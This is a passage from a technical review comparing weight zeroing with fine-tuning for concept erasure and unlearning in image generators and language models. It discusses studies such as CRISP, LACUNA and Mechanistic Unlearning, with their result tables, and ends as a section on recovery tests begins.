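Suppose that zeroing leaves the concept in 5% of images and lowers accuracy on other classes by 6 points, while fine-tuning leaves it in 1% and lowers that accuracy by 12. These results don't show which edit is better. If zeroing more weights to reach 1% would lower accuracy on other classes by 9 points, zeroing is better, and if it would lower it by 20, fine-tuning is better. Removing the last few percent can greatly reduce accuracy on other classes. When Nguyen and colleagues tripled the negative components instead of doubling them, accuracy on the target fell by only another 3 points, but accuracy on other classes fell by another 35.

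It is therefore better to vary the strength of each edit and plot erasure against side effects. For zeroing, the strength is the number of components zeroed, and for fine-tuning it can be the number of steps or the weight of the preservation loss.

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, drew such curves for three ways of training a language model to forget hazardous knowledge. Their own method, CRISP, uses sparse autoencoders to find features that are active more often, and more strongly, on hazardous text than on related harmless text. It then trains a small add-on to the weights with a loss that has three parts:

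α·(activation of those features on hazardous text) + β·(change in internal activations on harmless text) + γ·(the same change on a few sentences about the topic)

The last part keeps the model's writing fluent when the topic comes up. Unlike zeroing, which turns a feature off for every text, this training can keep a feature off for advanced virology and leave it on for general biology.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 (8B) after CRISP, RMU and ELM, each at the best of the 200 settings tried for it.

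| Method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | Ordinary computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 76.8% | 41.0% | 54.0% |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 30.8% | 53.0% |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 33.7% | 55.0% |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 29.4% | 53.0% |

In biology, CRISP did better than the other two methods on both measures, and the curves show the same result. In cybersecurity, Ashuach and colleagues report that the curves for all three methods are similar. CRISP erases 4 points more than RMU in the table, mostly because of the setting the selection procedure happened to pick for each method.

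This comparison is a good model for others, but all three of its methods train the weights. It therefore doesn't show how well setting the same features to zero would work, which is the simpler edit that CRISP is meant to improve on. Ashuach and colleagues object to editing features while the model runs mainly on security grounds, because anyone who has the weights can switch such an edit off.

### Counting the cost

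Published running times are hard to compare. Mansi and colleagues timed TRuST with CSR at 15 minutes on an A100 GPU, about 14 times as long as the 66 seconds Nguyen and colleagues measured for CAD-Erase on an A5000. The A100 is faster, so the gap would probably be wider on equal hardware. The two methods also edit different layers and use different numbers of images, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much longer it takes to train a set of weights than to zero it.

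The time counted for an edit should include finding the components. Setting weights to zero takes almost no time, so nearly all of the time for zeroing goes into computing the scores. When the mask moves during training, finding the components can also take up most of the training time. Each step of SalUn++ took about four times as long as a step of SalUn, so about three quarters of it went into the mask. If both edits use the same fixed list, finding it takes the same time for both, and fine-tuning takes longer overall because of its training steps.

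Trying different settings adds to the running time. A method that takes 10 minutes per run needs about 33 hours to try 200 settings. Zeroing usually has fewer settings to try, often just the share of weights to remove. Methods based on sparse autoencoders also require someone to train the autoencoder, and most papers that use a public one don't count that training.

### The same objective with different parts

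An older study came closer to matching the objective. Li, Davies and Nadeau (*Circuit Breaking*, 2023) tried to stop GPT-2 Small from producing toxic text. They treated the model as 158 parts, mostly attention heads and feed-forward layers, with 11,611 connections between them. Cutting a connection stops one part from receiving another's output, but other parts can still receive it.

To choose the connections, they gave each one a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the signal passes normally, and at 0 either zero or the signal's average replaces it. They trained these numbers, leaving the weights alone, to lower

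(loss on ordinary text) − α·(loss on toxic text) + λ·(number of cut connections)

and then rounded each number to 0 or 1. So zeroing can make use of a preservation loss after all, if training chooses what to zero. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on the first two terms. The value of α was 0.2 for fine-tuning and for zeroing, and 0.15 for the version with averages.

The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 1, which a classifier assigned to the model's continuations. The "worst prompts" are those that the original model continued with highly toxic text.

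| Edit | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| Zero 12 connections | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| Replace 84 with averages | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.18 | 4.52 |
| Fine-tune | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.24 | 7.40 |

Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the toxicity without harming performance on ordinary text alone. But when ordinary text followed toxic text, the loss rose from 4.62 to 7.40, so the model typically gave the correct next word about a sixteenth of its former probability. The training loss covered ordinary text and toxic text only separately, so it did not penalize worse predictions when one followed the other. Cutting connections did not impair the model's predictions of ordinary text after toxic text, but it removed much less toxicity.

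Fine-tuning also met the training objective far better, raising the loss on toxic text from 4.95 to 11.82, while zeroing 12 connections raised it to only 5.03. This fits the earlier argument that training can reach settings that zeroing can't. However, fine-tuning could change every weight, while the other method could only cut connections and was penalized for each cut. Li and colleagues also tested fine-tuning at only one strength, and a gentler version might have matched the toxicity of the cut models with less damage.

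In an appendix, they applied the same selection method to a small classifier of handwritten digits, where each connection is a single weight. They zeroed 400 of about 38,000 weights, using only 30 examples of the digit they wanted it to forget. Accuracy on that digit fell from nearly perfect to 21%, about the level of guessing, while accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 97%. They didn't fine-tune this classifier for comparison.

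### Training a block to reproduce an edited output

Some newer methods first set a target output for a layer and then train the layer to produce it. *Concept Acupuncturist* does this with one cross-attention block of an image generator, chosen from four for which other researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders. It uses 50 prompts per concept. Each feature's score is its share of its block's total activation on prompts with the concept, minus its share on prompts without it. The method selects the block that contains the highest-scoring feature and keeps every feature in that block with at least a fifth of the top score.

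If feature j has activation zⱼ and score sⱼ, its new activation is

a·(sⱼ / s_max)·zⱼ

where s_max is the top score and a is a negative number, usually between −5 and −9 on SDXL-Turbo. The decoder turns the altered features back into an output for the block. The block's weights then learn to give this output for prompts with the concept and the original output for other prompts. Because the program stores the block's inputs and target outputs in advance, training doesn't have to run the rest of the model.

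The paper compares this with ConceptPrune, which zeroes weights in the feed-forward layers, and with SAeUron, which alters features each time the model generates an image. The erasure column below gives the share of images in which a detector no longer finds the concept, averaged over nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. FID compares images of other concepts before and after the edit.

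| Model | Method | Erasure | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, 4 steps | ConceptPrune | 45.0% | 37.4 |
| SDXL-Turbo, 4 steps | SAeUron | 22.9% | 27.8 |
| SDXL-Turbo, 4 steps | Concept Acupuncturist | 69.1% | 30.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | ConceptPrune | 77.9% | 197.3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | SAeUron | 42.1% | 47.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Concept Acupuncturist | 89.2% | 43.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ConceptPrune | 51.3% | 81.1 |
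| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SAeUron | 97.4% | 266.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Concept Acupuncturist | 95.4% | 82.3 |

The trained block erased more than ConceptPrune on all three models. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detector still found churches in 72% of ConceptPrune's images and parachutes in 74%. When Nguyen and colleagues ran ConceptPrune on the same model, the average accuracy across ten kinds of object was only 13%. The prompts and detectors differ, but a gap this large suggests that ConceptPrune's settings here were too weak. On SDXL-Turbo, ConceptPrune changed only 0.25% of the U-Net's parameters, while the trained block contained 13.6% of them.

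The comparison with SAeUron on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is closer to a test on the same components, because both methods used the same autoencoders and select features in similar ways. SAeUron changed the features directly, while the other method trained the block to imitate such a change. They erased about equally well, but FID was 267 with the direct edit and 82 with training. Training may have reduced the damage because the block also learned to leave other prompts alone.

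However, most of that gap may come from the settings. When Mansi and colleagues tested SAeUron on nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID changed by only 0.33, but in this comparison its FID for nudity was 310. The two papers calculate FID differently, but badly broken pictures would score poorly on either measure. SAeUron was probably run at too high a strength, and testing it at several strengths would show how much of the damage was avoidable.

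The experiments on SDXL-Turbo include such a test for the trained block, with the strength *a* ranging from −3 to −10. Stronger values generally erased more and raised FID. At −3, pictures still had Van Gogh's star patterns, so setting the features to zero would probably have left even more of the style. At the strengths used for nudity, the person sometimes disappeared from the picture.

Training one block on an A800 GPU took 11 minutes, or a little over 2 minutes with lower-precision arithmetic, after 14 seconds of data preparation. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the lower-precision version took about a minute, close to the time CAD-Erase takes on a slower GPU. These times exclude training the autoencoders.

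ConceptPrune prevented nudity better than training the block did on three sets of risky or adversarial prompts. On average across the sets, 2.8% of prompts produced nudity in SDXL-Turbo after ConceptPrune and 8.6% after training the block, compared with 30.6% in the original model. None of these prompts targeted SDXL-Turbo, and one set came from an attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so attacks aimed at the edited models might succeed more often.

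### Sparing the features that zeroing disturbs

In a sparse autoencoder, the directions that represent different features usually overlap, so removing one feature also changes others. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this without training. The paper calls its method "gradient orthogonalization", but the method is a closed-form projection that runs each time the model generates an image, and it uses no gradient of a loss.

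The method first finds the features that respond more to unsafe prompts than to safe ones. It removes them from the layer's activation h, runs the result through the autoencoder again, and notes which other features have changed most. These are the coupled features. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the coupled features' directions, and d is the combined contribution of the unsafe features, the edit is

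h̃ = h − λ·(d − QQᵀd)

The term QQᵀd is the part of d that lies along the protected directions. For example, if d is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is the first axis, zeroing the unsafe features subtracts (3, 4), which changes the protected feature by 3. The projection reduces d to (0, 4), so the protected feature keeps its value. Shi and colleagues set λ to 3, so they would subtract (0, 12) in this example, three times what zeroing removes along the second axis.

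They tested the method on nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID here is meant to measure the change from the original model's images.

| Edit | Nudity detections | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 31.34 | – |
| Suppress the unsafe features directly | 17 | 30.87 | 16.64 |
| Suppress only the coupled features | 604 | 29.95 | 25.86 |
| OrthoEraser | 5 | 31.33 | 1.15 |

Suppressing the coupled features alone barely reduced nudity and made ordinary images much worse, so those features seem worth protecting. Suppressing random features instead of the unsafe ones left 598 detections, which indicates that the choice of features matters too.

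The row for direct suppression is less reliable. Its three figures are identical to those for SNCE, an earlier method that edits one or a few neurons, in the paper's main table, so the row may not show the effect of zeroing the features that OrthoEraser selects. If the figures come from the SNCE paper, the FID may also use a different reference set, such as real photographs, and then 16.64 and 1.15 would not be comparable. The edits may also differ in strength, since OrthoEraser subtracts three times the projected contribution. Subtracting d itself at several values of λ, using the same features and reference images, would separate the benefit of the projection from that of a stronger edit.

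## Experiments that vary which parameters are trained

A strict location control keeps the training loss, the data and the number of trainable parameters the same, and varies only which parameters are trained. If training the parameters picked by an attribution score works no better than training an equal number picked at random, the score did not improve the edit, even if the edit works well. All the experiments below used language models.

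### Layers chosen by causal tracing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, ran an early test of this kind. They used causal tracing, which estimates how much each layer contributes to recalling a fact. The program first runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model completes with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. It then adds noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. Finally, it runs the noisy prompt again but restores the original feed-forward outputs in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

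(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

One study traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, then edited each fact at several layers to see whether edits worked better where the tracing effect was larger. Its main editing method, ROME, computes a small change to one feed-forward matrix that makes the model give a chosen false answer. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers.

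ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. The fine-tuning results are more informative. The table shows what share of the variation in success a regression explains using the choice of layer alone, and what share it explains when the tracing effect is added.

| Aim | Edit | Layer alone | Layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
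| Insert a false fact | ROME, one layer | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Erase a fact | Fine-tune one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Erase a fact | Fine-tune five layers | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Strengthen a fact | Fine-tune one layer | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| Strengthen a fact | Fine-tune five layers | 42.4% | 43.6% |

In erasure by fine-tuning, the choice of layer explains about two-thirds of the variation, and tracing explains almost none of the rest. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2 percentage points, in an artificial task that Hase and colleagues designed to resemble tracing. The result also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

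Hase and colleagues then located facts by setting the feed-forward outputs for the subject's words to zero in five layers at a time and recording how much of the correct answer's probability was lost. This loss was also nearly uncorrelated with ROME's success. So the damage from zeroing a layer poorly predicts where a trained or computed edit will work, at least for whole layers and short factual prompts. They suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to do so. Each layer adds to a running total, so an edit to one layer can override what several others contribute.

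### Attributed parameters against random ones

Lee and colleagues tested smaller units, which they call value vectors. Each is the row of weights that carries one feed-forward neuron's output to the rest of the model. They ranked the vectors by three methods, trained only the top 10% to forget a tenth of TOFU's fictional authors, and compared the result with training a random 10%. The Activations method ranks a vector by its length times its neuron's activation. The other two methods are MemFlex and WAGLE, which they adapted to score value vectors. All runs used the NPO loss.

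Their main measure starts from extraction strength:

1 − k/n

Extraction strength is 1 − k/n, where n is the length of the answer and k is how much of it one must supply before the model completes the rest correctly. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model needs the first 5, extraction strength is 0.75. It should be low for authors the model is meant to forget and high for the others. To vary the strength of the edit, Lee and colleagues mixed the weights of the original and trained models in steps of 5%. Their first measure is the area under the curve of forgetting against retention. Their second is TOFU's forgetting score when general usefulness has dropped to 95% of its original value. Higher is better on both.

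| Trained vectors | Llama 3.1 (8B), area | Llama, forgetting at 95% | OLMo 2 (7B), area | OLMo, forgetting at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random vectors did best in every column, though their lead over WAGLE in the first column is within the noise. The WAGLE paper reports a clear advantage over a random mask under NPO, so Lee and colleagues also repeated its original procedure, which selects 80% of individual weights. The area was 0.532 for WAGLE and 0.536 for random weights, and WAGLE's forgetting score was again worse. The two papers' results may differ because the WAGLE paper compared its masks at one point in training, when one mask may simply have been further along the same trade-off.

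Lee and colleagues set each learning rate, listed in the appendix, so that training would almost completely remove the target knowledge. In Llama, this took a rate of 0.00006 for random vectors and 0.00001 for those that WAGLE or Activations chose. Attribution may therefore have found vectors with more influence over the unwanted answers, but just as much over the answers to keep. If a study used one learning rate for all masks, the random mask would appear to fail at forgetting.

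### Training the true location

Attribution may have done worse than random selection because it picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew where the knowledge was. They first trained a model on the authors it should remember. They then picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the authors it would later have to forget, so that everything the model learned about these authors was in the chosen vectors. Finally, they made the model forget these authors by training either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

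The table gives the area under the curve, averaged over five random choices. WGA is a version of gradient ascent that gives more weight to words the model is confident about, and DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer.

| Loss | Llama, other vectors | Llama, true vectors | OLMo, other vectors | OLMo, true vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
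| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Knowing the true location made no detectable difference. All p-values were above 0.3, including those for the second measure. A repeat on invented personal records from LUME gave 0.482 for the true vectors and 0.473 for the others. Results varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between random choices, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but not one as large as the gap between NPO and DPO.

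These losses depend only on the final answer, which many settings of the weights could produce. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct target in Llama, training the vectors to make each feed-forward layer's output match that of the model never trained on the unwanted authors. The other vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as the true vectors.

This result is less strange given that a feed-forward layer's output is a sum over neurons. If one neuron adds a fact to the sum, training can make others add the opposite. The knowledge is then still in its original vectors, but the measures above cannot detect it because they use the same questions as the training. Lee and colleagues did not rephrase the questions or test whether further training brought the answers back. They also acknowledge that a model might behave differently if trained in the ordinary way, with all weights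 updated.

### Layers that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, did use such tests, and found that the location of the trained parameters matters. They distinguish two stages in recalling a fact. When a model processes an athlete's name, early feed-forward layers add information about the athlete, including their sport. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and attribution patching score components by their effect on the answer, so they tend to give higher scores to those in the later stage. Guo and colleagues call this approach output tracing and propose training the early layers instead.

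To find these layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict the correct sport from the model's activations after each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose steeply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma (7B) and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma 2 (9B) and Llama 3 (8B), so they trained the feed-forward parts of those layers. This method works only when the answers fall into a few categories, so for CounterFact, a collection of varied facts, they first identified the components that directly affect the answer. They then chose the feed-forward layers whose output most affected the answer through those components.

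One experiment trained models to forget which athletes play basketball but keep everything else they knew. The sets of parameters selected for training were equal in size, except in the last two rows of the table.

| Components trained | Basketball, original wording | Basketball, multiple choice | Other sports facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
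| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

After training only the components that attribution patching selected, the model never gave the right answer in the original wording but still chose it in 77% of multiple-choice questions. Training the fact-lookup layers instead lowered that to 11%, only about 9 points below the score from training the whole model. A model that merely lacked the information should guess among the four sports and score about 25%. The fact-lookup and whole-model versions both scored lower, so both may have learned to avoid "basketball".

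The random set is a poor control here because training it didn't erase the facts even in the wording used for training. Guo and colleagues tuned learning rates for three of their parameter sets and used the causal tracing rate for the random set. That rate may have been too low, since random vectors needed a higher one in the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

In a second task, they taught the models a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes. When they trained the fact-lookup layers, the models' rate of giving the new sport in multiple-choice questions was more than 40 points higher than when they trained any other set of components. They then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the lost answers when the edit had trained the fact-lookup layers, and up to 63% when it had trained components picked by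 causal tracing. However, edits to random components or the whole model resisted retraining nearly as well as edits to the fact-lookup layers, so the main lesson may be to avoid training the components that output tracing picks.

Guo and colleagues also applied their classifiers to the edited models. In the models edited using causal tracing, the classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers. This is partly inevitable, because training later layers can't change what earlier ones compute.

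On CounterFact, training the fact-lookup layers again gave the best multiple-choice results and slightly fewer errors on similar facts. Retraining never recovered more than 7% of the answers, so it did not distinguish between the methods. The two kinds of localization selected different parts of the model. In Gemma 2, the fact-lookup layers contain 1.13 billion parameters. Attribution patching selected only 9% of these and 60% of the feed-forward parameters that extract the answer, while causal tracing selected 36% and 30%.

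In an appendix, Guo and colleagues repeat the experiments with zeroing. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a list of ones and zeros to choose which weights to zero within each set of components. For basketball, every set reached low accuracy in the original wording, and the output-tracing sets needed far fewer zeroed weights. Only zeroing within the fact-lookup layers also removed the knowledge in multiple-choice questions, so location mattered in the same way for zeroing as for fine-tuning. The paper doesn't compare the two edits at equal forgetting, so it doesn't show which works better in those layers.

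### LACUNA: personal data in known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) combined a recovery test with knowledge whose location in the weights was known. They taught two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which excluded the embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks. Training text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights. Ordinary text, mixed in to preserve general ability, could change all the weights. Three groups were to be forgotten and three kept, so the data to forget went into about 15% of the eligible weights.

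After this training, they trained the last two layers to answer questions about people. From the people whose details the model had memorised, they selected 100 to forget and 100 to keep for each of four kinds of detail: email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences.

Boglioni and colleagues measure localization by an area under the curve, or AUC, which is unrelated to the area that Lee and colleagues use. Each weight gets a score for how much the unlearning method changed it, or for how far the change reversed what the weight had learned. The AUC is the probability that a random weight from the true location has a higher score than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three weights from the true location changed by 4, 3 and 1, and two from elsewhere changed by 2 and 0, the weight from the true location has the higher score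 in five of the six pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. Boglioni and colleagues tried several ways of scoring and reported the highest AUC for each unlearning method.

They tested three existing methods, MemFlex, SimNPO and AlphaEdit, along with a fourth called OracleGrad. SimNPO is a simpler form of NPO that needs no copy of the original model for comparison. AlphaEdit rewrites facts in a few early and middle layers while trying to leave other facts unchanged. OracleGrad is given the true location and trains only the weights there, using a simple loss called GradDiff. The table shows the results for email addresses. Exact match is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly.

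| Model | Method | AUC | Exact match, to forget | Exact match, to keep | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% | −1.8 |
| 1B | OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.2 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.5 |
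| 7B | SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100.0% | −28.8 |
| 7B | OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.5 |

SimNPO removes most of the unwanted data while changing the true weights barely more than the other weights. In the larger model, it also severely damages general knowledge, which OracleGrad avoids. MemFlex appears to match OracleGrad in the larger model because it leaves the right words ranked first, but the average probability of the answers to keep is close to zero after MemFlex, compared with 99.9% after OracleGrad.

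OracleGrad has a high AUC because the researchers told it which weights were the true ones. The AUC of 0.500 for MemFlex and AlphaEdit is also unsurprising. The true weights are scattered evenly through the model, so every module contains about the same share of them, and a method that selects whole modules can't single them out. When Boglioni and colleagues considered only the modules that each method edited, they still found no improvement. The test therefore measures whether a method changes the right weights, not whether an attribution score could have found them.

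In the recovery test, each edited model was trained on details it had memorised about other people, which the edit had not targeted. The test then counted how many of the 100 people to be forgotten had their details leaked at least once in 200 attempts. Models edited with AlphaEdit or MemFlex leaked email addresses for a large share of these people, those edited with SimNPO for fewer, and those edited with OracleGrad for the fewest.

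The pattern was weaker for other details. SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad for phone numbers and driver's licences, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. SimNPO and OracleGrad also tended to leak the same people, whose details may be harder to erase.

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. Their experiment is consistent with that but doesn't isolate the effect of targeting, because OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its loss as well as in which weights it trains. Running GradDiff on a different random 15% of the weights, or on all of them, would separate the two effects, but the paper reports neither run.

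It also has no zeroing experiment. Zeroing the chosen weights, which make up 15% of the model, would probably destroy much more than the personal data, because those weights already had a use before they were trained on it. Resetting them to their earlier values would be a closer equivalent.

It is also uncertain how well the results carry over to ordinary models. Knowledge learned without restrictions on which weights are trained may follow the model's structure instead of a random pattern, or may have no compact location. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted each group to 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised the details well enough to use. When they used whole attention heads and neurons instead of scattered weights, the models memorised the details about equally well, so a model can learn the same details in very different places.

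### Choosing weights by the effect of training them

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, separate two decisions that other studies often merge: which parameters to train at first, and whether to change the set along the way. They first tested whether the place that stores a fact is the best place to remove it. They taught Qwen2.5 (7B) 36 synthetic facts, each through one of two routes, the model's own weights or LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices beside them. A score based on the model alone identified the route with an AUC of 0.981. They then used NPO to remove each fact, training either the weights or LoRA. LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, and the route that stored the fact was the better one for only 17.

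The figure of 17 is less striking than it looks because the design appears to have used each route for half of the facts. If LoRA is almost always the better route, it will match the storage route for about half of the facts, however good or bad the score is. As with the choice of layer in the study by Hase and colleagues, one place to edit was better for nearly every fact, regardless of where the fact was stored. The experiment shows that an accurate map of storage can be useless for choosing where to edit, but it compared only two options, so it provides little evidence about choosing among thousands of neurons.

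To choose the initial set, Qian and colleagues estimate what a training step would do. For a group of weights, let u be the direction in which the unlearning loss would move them (with a minus sign) and g the gradient of some test loss. A small step changes that test loss by about −η·(g·u), where g·u is the sum of the products over the group. Their Intervention Score combines four such estimates:

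(gain in forgetting − larger of the two predicted harms) / (change in neutral behaviour + ε)

The harms are to the data to be retained and to other protected behaviour, and they count as zero if both estimates are favourable. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Unlike the zeroing score w·g, the Intervention Score doesn't include the size of the weights. It does depend on the loss, and equal-sized sets selected for the NPO and SimNPO losses shared only about a quarter of their members.

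They compared their method with ten other ways of choosing which groups of weights to train, including random choice, on TOFU and on the larger LACUNA model. In each comparison, the groups were columns of feed-forward matrices, every method trained the same number of weights, and the score was forgetting minus damage. For TOFU, the table shows how far each method scored below the paper's own, so lower is better, but for LACUNA it shows the score itself, so higher is better.

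| Way of choosing | TOFU gap, NPO | TOFU gap, SimNPO | LACUNA score, NPO | LACUNA score, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.005 | 0.007 | 5.11 | 1.04 |
| GRAIL (gradients) | 0.002 | 0.001 | 5.61 | 1.58 |
| WAGLE | 0.136 | 0.298 | 6.25 | 1.47 |
| MemFlex | 0.095 | 0.210 | 6.37 | 1.75 |
| Projected Causal (causal estimates) | 0.111 | 0.132 | 6.54 | 1.33 |

On TOFU, random choice came third of ten under both losses, almost level with the paper's own method. This result agrees with Lee and colleagues. On LACUNA, random choice came ninth under NPO and last under SimNPO. The attribution methods are very unlikely to have done better there by finding columns with more of the true weights, because the random masks cover all columns about equally. They may have found columns where those weights had changed more, or where training had more effect. The rankings were also unstable, with Projected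 Causal first under NPO and eighth under SimNPO.

The results do not settle which choice of parameters is best. With a third loss, GradDiff, the paper's own method scored 102.6 on LACUNA, behind five of eight alternatives. Projected Causal scored highest, at 109.7. Most of the gap between the two came from birth cities. They were level when birth cities were excluded, and Projected Causal was slightly ahead in a repeat with new random seeds.

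### Changing the set once

Qian and colleagues tested a method that takes less compute than updating the mask at every step. It changes the set of trained groups at most once, at step 160 of 200. The method first swaps the lowest-scoring 1% of the trained groups for the best untrained ones, then trains the model with and without the swap for 20 steps. If the swap helps enough, the method returns to the model from step 160, trains five versions to the end with 0%, 1%, 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the groups swapped, and keeps the best.

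On LACUNA this raised the score from 1.326 to 1.328 under NPO, from 1.680 to 1.688 under SimNPO and from 102.46 to 102.63 under GradDiff. Of the 12 GradDiff runs, six improved and six tied. None could score lower, because the unchanged set is always one of the options and the program picks the winner by the same final score that the paper reports. The repeat with new seeds gained only 0.01.

Trying all five options in every GradDiff run would have raised the score by 0.28, so swaps this late and this small could have added little. This is weak evidence against a mask that changes from the start, because such a mask can replace far more of its members. The single revision required fairly little extra computation, averaging 1.45 times the computation of a fixed set under GradDiff.

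### When the location matters

These results are easier to reconcile if training can suppress an answer without removing its source. Suppose neuron A writes a fact with strength 3, neuron B writes nothing about it, and both have an activation of 1 on the training prompts. Training only A can reduce its contribution to 0. Training only B can make B write −3, which cancels A's contribution and gives the same total. If a different wording activates A at 1 but B at only 0.5, the total stays at 0 after the first edit, but the fact returns with strength 1.5 after the second. Further training that changes when B is active could also bring the fact back.

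This account would explain why Lee and colleagues found no benefit from training the true location, since they tested the same questions they trained on, while Guo and colleagues found a benefit when they changed the question format. It would also explain why training the whole model did nearly as well as training only the fact-lookup layers, since training the whole model changes those layers too. The account remains a hypothesis until someone trains true and random locations with the same loss and then tries to recover the knowledge in both cases.

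Zeroing B cannot compensate for what other components contribute, so it leaves the fact at 3. Zeroing therefore depends much more on an accurate attribution score than training does. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) gives some support for this difference. It identifies hundreds of "concept vectors" in language model weights, each encoding one concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed the knowledge while the model was running. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

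For an image generator, this complicates the proposal by Nguyen and colleagues to fine-tune the components with the highest scores. Fine-tuning them could work well by the usual measures, but fine-tuning the same number of random components might work just as well. Any advantage of the attributed components is more likely to appear when someone tries to bring the concept back.

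## Tests of whether the erased concept can be recovered

Standard erasure scores measure how a model responds to ordinary prompts. A model that can still draw a concept, but does not when prompted in the usual words, can therefore get the same score as one that has lost the concept. Zeroing and fine-tuning may differ in how often they hide a concept without removing it.

### How a concept can survive an edit

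Suppose part of a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with weights (2, 1), and prompts for the concept give it the input (1, 1), so it outputs 3. Fine-tuning by gradient descent on the squared output lowers both weights equally until they reach (0.5, −0.5), where the output is 0. An unusual input, (4, −2), still produces 3, because fine-tuning cancelled the concept only on the inputs used in training. Zeroing both weights makes the output 0 for every input. But if zeroing misses the second weight, the weights become (0, 1), and the input (0, 3) restores the output of 3.

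The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 receives a prompt as 59,136 numbers, and actual sentences produce only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Recovery tests search different parts of this input space, or change something other than the input.

| Test | What the tester changes | What a recovery suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed adversarial prompts | The wording, without using the edited model | The edit covers too few wordings |
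| Optimised prompts | The wording, fitted to the edited model | Some text still leads to the concept |
| Optimised text vectors | The numbers the text encoder would supply | The model can still draw the concept if steered to it |
| Visual context | Part of the picture | The model can complete the concept |
| Further training | The weights | The concept is easy to relearn |
| Lower precision | The rounding of the weights | The edit relied on very small changes |

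The last test is more likely to recover a concept erased by fine-tuning than one erased by zeroing. If training moves a weight from 0.4000 to 0.4003, rounding to three decimal places undoes the change, but a weight set to zero stays zero in the usual number formats.

Researchers can also look for the concept in the weights without trying to make the model produce it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* did this in language models by examining the vectors that encode each concept. This is more direct than an attack, but it requires knowing which vectors to inspect, and a vector can remain intact after the rest of the network has stopped using it.

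### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

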